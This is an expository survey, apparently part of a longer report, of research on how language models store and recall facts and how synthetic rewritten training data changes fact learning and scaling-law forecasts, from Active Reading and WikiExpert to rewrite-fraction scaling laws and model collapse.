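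Even a plainly wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if, in at least one of two formats, the model could usually supply it after reading the passage before it in the article. It counted a fact as known if the model answered four questions about it correctly most of the time, two of them asked in the reverse direction.

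By these definitions, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26–34%. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one test for a fact to count as stored, but all four for it to count as known. The facts also come from Wikipedia, so they are less obscure than those in Li's hardest tiers. Still, model size affects storage and recall differently. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while stored facts accounted for a growing share of the errors.

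A fact's rarity seems to affect recall more than storage in the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20 percentage points, although none of the questions needed more than one step.

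Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may recall where Oasis played their first show but not which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When Calderon and colleagues offered a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models had stored the link between the two names in both directions.

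## Teaching facts with synthetic text

Models can store facts that they later fail to recall, partly because of how the training text presents them. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023, in an earlier part of the series that includes their capacity estimates.

### Why repetition teaches facts poorly

They used the same kind of invented biographies, this time for 100,000 people, with six facts in six sentences each. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies for 540 passes. Then they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of this second half, but not on any questions about them.

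With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. A 682-million-parameter model failed too, even after 1,350 passes. Changing the wording and the order of the sentences made an enormous difference:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
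| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers called probes to read facts from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, a probe identified the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to everything earlier in the biography, such as the birth date and the university. That let it recite the text but didn't help it answer a question that gave only a name. The model did answer a third of the questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies.

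When the order of the facts varies, the person's name is the only reliable clue to what comes next. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on text about other people, not only on how often the fact appears. When only some of the people had several biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had just one. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

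### Expanding a small library

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with real documents. It used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 39.5% without access to the texts. Further training on the texts themselves lowered its score to 38.2%, possibly because training heavily on such a narrow collection damaged the model's general abilities.

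Their alternative, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how two or three of them relate. An article on dentistry might produce one passage about fluoride and enamel and another about dentists and checkups. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the larger set raised the score to 56.2%. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Simply rephrasing the documents helped much less as the amount of text grew.

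EntiGraph isn't supposed to add any facts, so it may seem odd that it helps. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which knowledge is a table of pairs that the language model can connect. A document may connect A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Each synthetic passage picks a random pair and, if a chain of known connections joins the two, spells out the chain. Early passages often add something new, while later ones mostly repeat what is already there. After *t* passages, the share of pairs that the model can connect is approximately

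$$p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of pairs connected in the original documents, and *C* sets how much the passages can eventually add. The pairs fall into groups that fill in at different rates, where *μ* is a group's share of the pairs and *a* is its rate. The curve rises linearly at first, then by equal amounts per doubling, and finally levels off. It fits the measured scores closely, but this only weakly supports the explanation because a sum of many exponentials can fit most smooth rising curves.

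The improvement could also have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. To test this, Yang and colleagues had a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write 334 million tokens. Scores were lower overall but rose at the same rate, so most of the improvement probably came from the documents.

### Active Reading

EntiGraph applies one method to every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) instead had a model propose several ways to study each document and then apply each one separately. For a Wikipedia article about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the model suggested making a timeline of the winners, putting their names into a song, and associating each winner with something familiar. In a second version, the researchers also described the upcoming test in the prompt, for example as a trivia competition, and had the model think of likely questions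 first.

Their main test was SimpleWikiQA, the 3,449 questions in SimpleQA with a source on Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on text generated from those Wikipedia pages, using about 4 billion words and the same number of training steps for each method. They also used FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings. The second column below covers only the FinanceBench questions that mainly require finding a piece of information.

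| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66% | 61% |
| No further training, but the document supplied with the question | 66% | 85% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the right page. That is impressive, but the original model wasn't very good at using the page; Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91% when it had the documents. On the full set of FinanceBench questions, many of which need calculation or other reasoning, a model trained with Active Reading scored only 27%, while the original model scored 44% with the documents.

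The 66% also depends on the researchers choosing the pages that the test was about. It measures how well a model can learn a given set of documents, not how much a general-purpose model of that size would know.

### Variety and coverage

Active Reading's advantage does not seem to come from including more of the answers in its text. Lin and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model judge whether each piece of synthetic text contained enough to answer any of 100 questions. With every method, most of the questions were answerable after about 75 pieces per document. Generated question-answer pairs covered the most questions, but the model trained on them scored 18 points lower than the one trained with the best version of Active Reading.

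The researchers then measured variety with self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that one synthetic document shares with others made from the same source. Paraphrases and generated questions overlapped heavily, even in small amounts. Active Reading produced less overlap, and the version that described the test produced the least. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the comparison covers only four methods, which also differ in format and content, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from variety.

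Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a cleaner comparison. Using an early copy of the model, the developers trained on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured accuracy on SimpleQA:

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

Training on a single rewrite ten times gave 3.6 points of the 5.2-point gain. Using ten different rewrites added another 1.6 points, some of which could be chance on a test of this size. So the form of the rewritten text seems to have helped more here than the number of versions. For the final model, Kimi Team rewrote each large collection of text at most twice.

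Two papers from March 2026 complicate the case for Active Reading. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the self-chosen strategies with seven fixed prompts for things like key concepts, a case study or a teacher's explanation. This scored 91.3% on questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, compared with 90.3% for Active Reading. On QuALITY, it scored 57.0%, compared with 51.8% for Active Reading and 52.3% for plain generated questions. Active Reading's text was at least as varied as SPA's on all four measures that Tang and colleagues calculated for the Wikipedia passages, so variety can't be the only thing that affects the scores.

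Too little variety does seem to hurt performance. Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, a method that trains the generating model by rewarding it for text that raises test scores. SEAL did best with small amounts of text, but its output became repetitive. At 120 million tokens it reached 74.2%, compared with 86.9% for simple rephrasing.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested variety more directly. Each time they rewrote a document with Active Reading, they focused the rewrite on a different question. This made the text more varied, and accuracy rose faster as they added more of it. They also found that training on generated questions gave higher accuracy than Active Reading when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both, the reverse of Lin's result. Their answers included short explanations and Lin's did not, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

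When Han and colleagues used each method alone, accuracy levelled off before 700 million tokens. With an equal mixture of Active Reading documents and generated questions, accuracy kept improving and reached 67.0% on QuALITY, slightly better than giving the model a search tool for the documents without this training. Even training on questions about medical records helped the model learn facts from unrelated stories. The model seems to have learned how to recall facts in general, much as training on questions about half of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people helped a model answer questions about the other half.

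The ranking of these methods therefore depends on details such as the test and the answer format. The advantage of restating documents over repeating them is much more consistent.

Coverage of facts can still matter when there is less synthetic text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent reported in *AFCS* (October 2026) that common rewriting methods often leave out table rows, list entries and exact dates. For documents with at least 100 facts, text generated by one widely used method included only 61% of them. They instead extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and generated text around individual facts, which raised coverage of such documents to 83%.

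After 20 billion tokens of training on this text, a 7-billion-parameter model's SimpleQA score rose from 3.6% to 5.6%, compared with a score of 4.0% for ordinary rewriting. Wang and colleagues generated only about 2,900 tokens per article, which leaves little room for minor details. The largest version of Active Reading generated nearly 60 times as many per article, so it had many more chances to include each fact.

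### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

SimpleWikiQA is based on pages that make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles, making the collection 4 or 16 times larger, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. Even the larger collection was less than 2% of Wikipedia, so teaching a model the rest looked difficult.

They made two changes to get around this. They raised the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, to 30 times its earlier value. They thought the small updates had kept the model from using enough of its capacity for new facts. Larger updates also damaged what the model already knew, so they added much more ordinary training text to help it recover.

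In a series of runs, each model trained on the original pages for 5,000 steps, but the pages' share of the training was reduced from 80% to 2.5% across the runs. The rest of the training was an equal mix of ordinary text and Active Reading text from other Wikipedia articles. Some models trained with higher shares of the original pages recalled the facts poorly. One was asked who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. In the run with the lowest share, recall returned to its original level, although the model had trained on the facts no more than the others had.

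Lin and colleagues don't know why. The ordinary text may have restored an ability the model needs for recall, or helped it learn new facts. The runs with more ordinary text also included more Wikipedia text and lasted up to 32 times as long, so the experiment can't separate these effects. A forecaster who had seen only the first experiment could easily have mistaken a problem with the training settings for a limit on how much an 8-billion-parameter model can hold.

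The researchers then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles and mixed them with a trillion tokens of ordinary text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four passes through this mixture, or 8 trillion tokens in total, and called the result WikiExpert-8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | WikiExpert-8B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.3% | 23.5% | 17.1% | 24.9% |
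| NaturalQuestions | 29.0% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.5% | 82.7% | 82.9% |

SimpleQA covers obscure facts, while the other two tests cover more familiar ones. WikiExpert beat a model about 50 times its size on the obscure facts but not on the familiar ones. Its scores on some other tasks fell, from 54.4% to 48.6% on the school word problems in GSM8K and from 48.0% to 39.4% on MBPP, a programming test.

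### What WikiExpert does to a forecast based on size

Suppose a forecaster has only the two Llama models and assumes that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters is about 1.7 tenfold increases, so the line for SimpleQA rises by 9.8 / 1.7, or about 5.8 points per tenfold increase. WikiExpert's gain of 16.2 points is worth 2.8 such increases, which would take a model with about 5 trillion parameters. The same calculation for the other tests gives very different sizes:

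| Test | Gain per tenfold increase in size | WikiExpert's gain | Size needed for WikiExpert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 5.8 points | 16.2 points | about 5 trillion |
| NaturalQuestions | 7.3 points | 2.2 points | about 16 billion |
| TriviaQA | 10.8 points | 4.2 points | about 20 billion |

Two models are too few to determine the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve through the same points gives about 2 trillion parameters for SimpleQA instead of 5 trillion. Either way, the forecast is off by a factor of hundreds on one test and only about two on the others, so no single "effective size" describes what the model knows.

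Including training compute in the forecast wouldn't have corrected it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, only about 1% of the compute needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model's figure excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

A model's size limits how many facts it can store, but the training text largely determines which facts it stores. Suppose a model can store 1 million out of 10 million facts. On a test that samples evenly from all 10 million, it will score about 10% whichever facts it has stored. On a test drawn from one encyclopedia with 800,000 facts, it could score anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which facts it has stored.

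Real tests also cover a tiny part of a model's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits. If each answer in SimpleWikiQA takes 20 bits, all 3,449 answers take about 69,000 bits, less than 1/200,000 of that capacity. A developer could therefore change the score completely without noticeably changing how much the model stores. WikiExpert's result is evidence that it recalls obscure facts from Wikipedia better than Llama 3.1 405B, but not that it stores more facts overall.

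This is consistent with the close link between size and factual recall that Li found in released models. Those models were probably trained on broadly similar text, so they differed mainly in size. The link may not hold for a model whose developer deliberately teaches it particular facts. WikiExpert also makes it more plausible that obscure facts still take many parameters to store partly because developers haven't tried very hard to teach them.

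Model size still matters when models train on the same material. Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Active Reading text for SimpleWikiQA, and it scored 72% or 77%, depending on which model wrote the text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% at best. They also list a score of 76% for the larger model before this training, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.1% the 405-billion-parameter model scored on the full SimpleQA. In Wang's experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points on SimpleQA and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.0.

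Han and colleagues estimated how much synthetic text a model would need to train on to match the results of using a search tool. A 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times as many tokens as the original documents contain, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 813 times as many. Both figures are extrapolations, since the researchers trained these models on at most about 50 times the original amount.

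Learning all of Wikipedia is also much harder than learning a few thousand articles. WikiExpert's training included roughly 670,000 synthetic tokens per article, compared with very roughly 1.6 million in the SimpleWikiQA experiment. WikiExpert scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, while the model trained only on the relevant pages scored 66% on the Wikipedia questions. Only about a fifth of the full test falls outside that set, too little to explain most of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from limited capacity, less training on each fact, or both.

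### Synthetic data aimed at reasoning

Microsoft used synthetic data for a different purpose in Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). Synthetic text made up 40% of those tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Much of the synthetic text consisted of exercises, discussions and worked reasoning.

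| Test | Phi-3 (14B) | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 31.2% | 56.1% |
| SimpleQA | 7.6 | 3.0 |

The SimpleQA scores exaggerate how much less Phi-4 knows. After the main training, Abdin and colleagues taught it to decline questions that it probably couldn't answer. They used a score called F1, which rewards correct answers but gives only limited credit for avoiding wrong ones. If a model gets *c* questions right out of *n* and attempts *r* of them, then

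$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n+r}$$

A model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 6 right has an F1 score of 6%. If it attempts only 20 and gets 2 right, its score falls to 3.3%, even though it gives 18 wrong answers instead of 94. Phi-4 scored higher on SimpleQA before it learned to decline questions, but Abdin and colleagues think its final behaviour is better.

TriviaQA scores from before this later training are better evidence of what the synthetic data did. Phi-4 scored only 0.7 points below Phi-3 on TriviaQA and 8.9 points above it on MATH. But Abdin and colleagues also trained 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web pages. On TriviaQA, a model trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points below Phi-3, and one trained on text that was half rewritten web pages scored 7.7 points below, though both beat Phi-3 on MATH.

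A rewrite can teach only the facts in its source, which probably explains why this seems to conflict with the evidence that rewrites teach facts better than original text. Phi-4's developers had about 290 billion tokens of rewrites and 1.3 trillion tokens of filtered web pages, and the web pages probably contained many more distinct facts. In shorter experiments with data mixtures, combining synthetic text with web pages gave a TriviaQA score 10.6 points higher than combining it with rewrites, but a MATH score 1.9 points lower.

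Compared with earlier models of the same size, Phi-4 was much better at mathematics and slightly worse at trivia, while WikiExpert was much better at obscure facts and worse at word problems. A forecast based on parameter count would have predicted no change for either model.

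## How synthetic data changes scaling laws

Developers change the training text and many other things between one model and the next, such as the number of layers or the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested which of these changes make older models a poor guide to newer ones.

### Which changes break an old forecast

They used loss-to-loss laws, which are curves that give a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another. A developer might use one to convert the loss on web pages into the loss on the correct answers to an exam:

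$$L_{\text{exam}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{web}}-E_{\text{web}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{exam}}$$

Each *E* is the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on that text with a given training set. *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve, and researchers fit them to existing models. Suppose *E* is 2 for web pages and 3 for the exam, *K* is 1.5 and *κ* is 1.2. If the web loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0, the exam loss falls from 5.44 to 4.50. Researchers call this form a shifted power law.

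Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted such curves to over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The checkpoints came from models with around 400 million parameters that they trained and from other developers' public models. They then changed one thing at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these fell on the old curve. A change can improve models without moving the curve. For example, if a new design learns faster, its models reach a lower point on the same curve, and the developer can still convert web loss into exam loss.

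Model size, the learning rate and the length of text the model reads at once made almost no difference to the curve. Changing the tokenizer generally made a small difference, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network. Only changing the training text moved the curve far, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

The pattern appears in these four models. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages chosen for their educational content, and C4 is a broader set of cleaned web pages.

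| Model | Training text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their average losses on the tests differ by 0.74, mostly because of MMLU. The model trained on C4 did slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense, so FineWeb-Edu isn't better training text for every test.

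This is why equal loss implies similar abilities only between models trained on the same data, and why a new synthetic mixture can make an old curve useless. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on existing collections of web pages and other text, so extending their result to synthetic data is an inference. Roberts and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained four models of the same size on the same number of tokens, varying only the share of rewrites:

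| Share of rewrites | Loss on general text | Loss on exam questions | Loss on mathematics | Loss on code | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.731 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.700 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

These losses are measured in bits per byte of text, not per token, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. The models trained on 0% and 100% rewrites differ by less than 1% in loss on general text, but the one trained on rewrites has a 40% lower loss on mathematics and about half the loss on code. A formula for predicting mathematics loss from general loss, fitted to models trained on natural text, would have greatly overestimated its mathematics loss.

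### A scaling law that includes rewrites

Roberts and colleagues try to rescue the forecast by making the rewrite fraction, *R*, an input to the scaling law:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R,D,T)$$

The terms for model size *N* and training tokens *D* are the same as in the standard law. *E(R)* replaces the constant *E*, the loss that remains with unlimited size and data. *F* is a penalty for repeating natural documents, and *T* is the number of natural tokens available.

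The formula for *E(R)* treats the test text as having two parts. Natural documents are better preparation for one part, such as casual conversation, while rewrites are better preparation for the other, such as worked solutions:

$$E(R) = E_0 - \lambda_n \ln\!\big(1-(1-\rho_n)R\big) - \lambda_s \ln\!\big(\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\big)$$

The term with *λₙ* raises the loss as rewrites displace natural documents, and the term with *λₛ* lowers it as rewrites are added. The two *λ* values reflect how much of the test text belongs to each part. The two *ρ* values describe how well each kind of training text covers the part that suits the other kind. For general text, the published constants give these values:

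| Rewrite fraction | 0% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E(R)* | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.790 |

The first 10% of rewrites brings over 90% of the possible gain. The gain then stays nearly flat up to 50%, so a developer who slightly misses the optimum loses almost nothing.

*R* doesn't appear in the terms for size and data, so under this law rewrites change the loss a model would eventually reach but not how quickly it gets there. This seems to be approximately true. Roberts and colleagues took the best run at each combination of compute and rewrite fraction and subtracted the loss of the matching run without rewrites. The differences fell close to a single curve over a 3,333-fold range of compute. A statistical test found that the best balance between model size and data shifts slightly with *R*, but the penalty for ignoring this shift was at most 0.0015 bits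 per byte.

The repetition penalty matters only when natural text runs out:

$$F = P\,(1-R)^{s}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)$$

The fraction (1 − *R*)*D*/*T* is the number of passes through the natural text, and only passes after the first count toward the penalty. Suppose a developer has 5 billion natural tokens and trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Without rewrites, training takes six passes, and the fitted constants for this model size (*P* = 0.0174, *s* = 2.08) give a penalty of 0.087. If half the training tokens are rewrites, training takes three passes and the penalty falls to 0.008. However, the exponent *s* is poorly determined, because estimates range from about 1.5 to 8 across the four model sizes tested.

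### What rewriting costs

Rewrites also take compute to generate. A rewriter with *Nᵣ* parameters uses about 2*Nᵣ* operations to read each token of the source and another 2*Nᵣ* to write each new one. If a rewrite is as long as its source, the total cost is

$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD$$

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter with a rewrite fraction of 30% adds 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 34%. The same rewriter and rewrite fraction add only 3.4% for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. With a fixed rewrite fraction, this percentage depends only on the rewriter's size relative to the model's, because the number of tokens cancels out.

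The best fraction of rewritten text in the training data grows with the compute budget because generating the rewrites takes compute. If it took none, the best fraction for general text would be about 33% at any budget. When that compute is counted, the best fraction is under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²².

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. The rewriter in the main experiments was SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, an open model whose training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, 11 times the compute of the largest run in the study. On the other hand, the formula counts all the compute used to generate the rewrites toward each model, although a developer can use the same rewrites for many models.

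### How the forecasts turned out

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations and tested it at 10²². All four models in the comparison above had lower losses on general text than forecast, by 0.9% to 1.4%. The law correctly predicted that the model with 32% rewrites would have the lowest loss of the four, though the loss was 1.1% below the forecast. That model's lead over the one with 50% rewrites was only 0.5%, less than the forecast errors, but the errors were all in the same direction and so didn't change the ranking.

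These models had 21.9 billion parameters and were trained on 76 billion tokens, or about 3.5 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and many released models use far more. The forecast is therefore good evidence for large models trained briefly, but weaker evidence for models trained on trillions of tokens.

The best rewrite fraction also depends on the test. Roberts and colleagues fitted the law separately to each kind of text and trained models at the fraction it recommended:

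| Text used to measure loss | Best rewrite fraction, ignoring cost | Actual loss compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 33% | 1% lower |
| Exam questions | 77% | 4% higher |
| Mathematics | 100% | 14% higher |
| Code | 100% | 32% higher |

So the 1.1% error applies only to general text. Roberts and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger errors. They had tuned the training settings on general text, which includes no dedicated mathematics source and only one code source. Code also makes up at most 0.8% of lines in any format of the rewrites, so even training entirely on them provides few examples of it.

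The optimum for mathematics and code is probably high because the rewriter, SmolLM2, was trained on specialised collections of both, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks. Its rewrites can include some of what it learned from them, so part of the gain is distillation and might not appear with a rewriter that had learned nothing beyond the source documents.

Even the 33% for general text is an average over sources with very different best fractions. The test set, Paloma, gives its 16 sources equal weight. The best fraction is about 89% for its collection of programming languages, but zero for Wikipedia and the web collections C4 and RefinedWeb throughout the range of compute used for fitting. In the largest models, the programming source accounted for a third of the total improvement from 32% rewrites. In mathematics, 50% rewrites reduced the loss on school word problems from 0.825 to 0.450 but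 raised it from 2.794 to 3.140 on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems.

The law's constants also depend on the source documents. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger collection of web pages, the best fraction for general text fell to about 8% and the gain from rewriting shrank from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte. The law accounts for how much text a developer rewrites but not for the source, the rewriter or the style of rewriting, so a developer who changes any of these may need to fit it again.

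### Whether a model can overtake its rewriter

A model trained on rewrites can predict some kinds of text better than the model that wrote them. In the comparison by Roberts and colleagues, the 21.9-billion-parameter model with 32% rewrites predicted text better than the rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Across all 16, it was slightly worse, at 0.983 against 0.972, mostly because it was much worse at code.

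This comparison somewhat favors the new model. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct has had extra training to follow instructions, and it predicts ordinary text less well than the version without that training. The new model does better than that version on only 3 of the 16 sources. It also has 13 times as many parameters, so one would expect it to make better use of the natural documents that make up most of its training text.

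In their experiments with rewriters the same size as the new model, Roberts and colleagues taught each rewriter the formats with 4,000 examples from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. These examples totaled only 7 million tokens, so they could pass on little outside knowledge. Each rewriter then repeatedly rewrote the 5 billion tokens of web text it had trained on.

Mixing in these rewrites still beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. With the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter model ended at 1.51 bits per byte after 24 passes over the natural text, and at about 1.16 when 71% of its training tokens were rewrites. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a developer would stop long before the 24th pass. The natural-text run's best saved checkpoint reached 1.24, before repetition made the model worse. The law put the best fraction of rewrites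 for this model slightly too low, at 47%, which gave a loss 1.1% higher than the 71% mixture.

### Lower loss without higher accuracy

All of these forecasts are about loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. In the largest models, 32% rewrites lowered the loss on exam questions from 0.731 to 0.700 but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 62.2%. With 100% rewrites, the loss was also lower than with none, but accuracy fell to 59.4%. The math and code tests measured how well the models predicted reference solutions, so they don't show how many problems the models could solve or whether their programs would run.

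Roberts and colleagues also fitted a version of the law directly to accuracy on the exam questions. It matched the smaller runs closely, with a typical error of under half a percentage point. For a larger model trained with the best mixture for questions, it forecast 64.7%, and the model scored 62.0%. An error of 2.7 points may sound small, but it is many times the difference in accuracy between 0% and 32% rewrites. (Turning a loss forecast into an accuracy forecast is a separate problem with its own methods.)

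### Other studies of synthetic mixtures

Kang and colleagues studied the same question a year earlier, using unfiltered web pages as the natural text. They fitted a separate scaling law to each mixture instead of putting the rewrite fraction into one formula. This avoids assuming that mixtures differ only in their floors, but it can't predict the result for a mixture that nobody has trained a model on.

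Kang and colleagues' forecasts were very accurate for short extrapolations. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41%, and curves fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the loss of 3-billion-parameter models to within 0.30%. Kang and colleagues also extended their curves to 8 trillion tokens and to 400 billion parameters, where they had no runs to check them.

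They found that, at the larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds natural text could reach the same loss as natural text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites was around 30%, close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues found for general text. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the source documents, rewriters and test sets all differed, and the best share on DCLM was only 8%.

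The two studies disagree about what happens as models grow. In Kang's experiments, the best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% for the smallest models and datasets to 30% for larger ones, but in the main experiments by Roberts and colleagues, it rose. Part of the reason is that Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used to generate rewrites, which discourages rewriting most when the model is small, while Kang and colleagues did not. Kang and colleagues also projected that synthetic data would become less useful in larger models, and Roberts and colleagues cite another study that concluded paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters. Their own 21.9-billion-parameter model is evidence against such a limit, at least for the formats they used.

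In Kang's study, mixtures with rewrites gave a lower loss than natural web pages, even though the natural pages were closest to the test sets in how often each word appeared. Choosing the mixture that best matched the test text by this measure would therefore not have given the lowest loss.

Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting styles by benchmark scores instead of loss. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The models in the first row were trained only on natural text.

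| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM, the best natural collection tested | 13.8 |
| Mathematical word problems | 15.3 |
| Tables | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| Summaries | 13.0 |
| Textbook-style passages of extracted knowledge | 11.8 |

Every synthetic mixture in this table has the same rewrite fraction, but their averages range from 11.8 to 15.3. A law that includes only the amount of rewriting can't account for this spread. Roberts and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the style constant. They used the four best formats in this table, and most of their rewrites came from the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released.

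The studies also differ on how good the rewriter must be. In Kang's tests, training on rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a lower loss than training on those from a 3-billion one, and a 70-billion one did no better. Niklaus and colleagues found a lower threshold, about 1 billion parameters, which also held when they trained a larger model with 6.2 billion parameters. That model's average score was 14.4 with a 270-million-parameter rewriter, 16.9 with a 1-billion one and 16.7 with a 27-billion one.

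One possible reason for the disagreement is that the rewriter's quality matters less when the mixture contains plenty of natural text. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter instead of one its own size. Using the larger rewriter closed 52% of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model when the training data was all rewrites, but at most 22% with the best mixture at each budget.

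### Model collapse

The experiments above use a single round of synthetic text, but model collapse builds up over many rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that models first lose rare material, and that their output later converges on a narrow range of text that barely resembles the original data.

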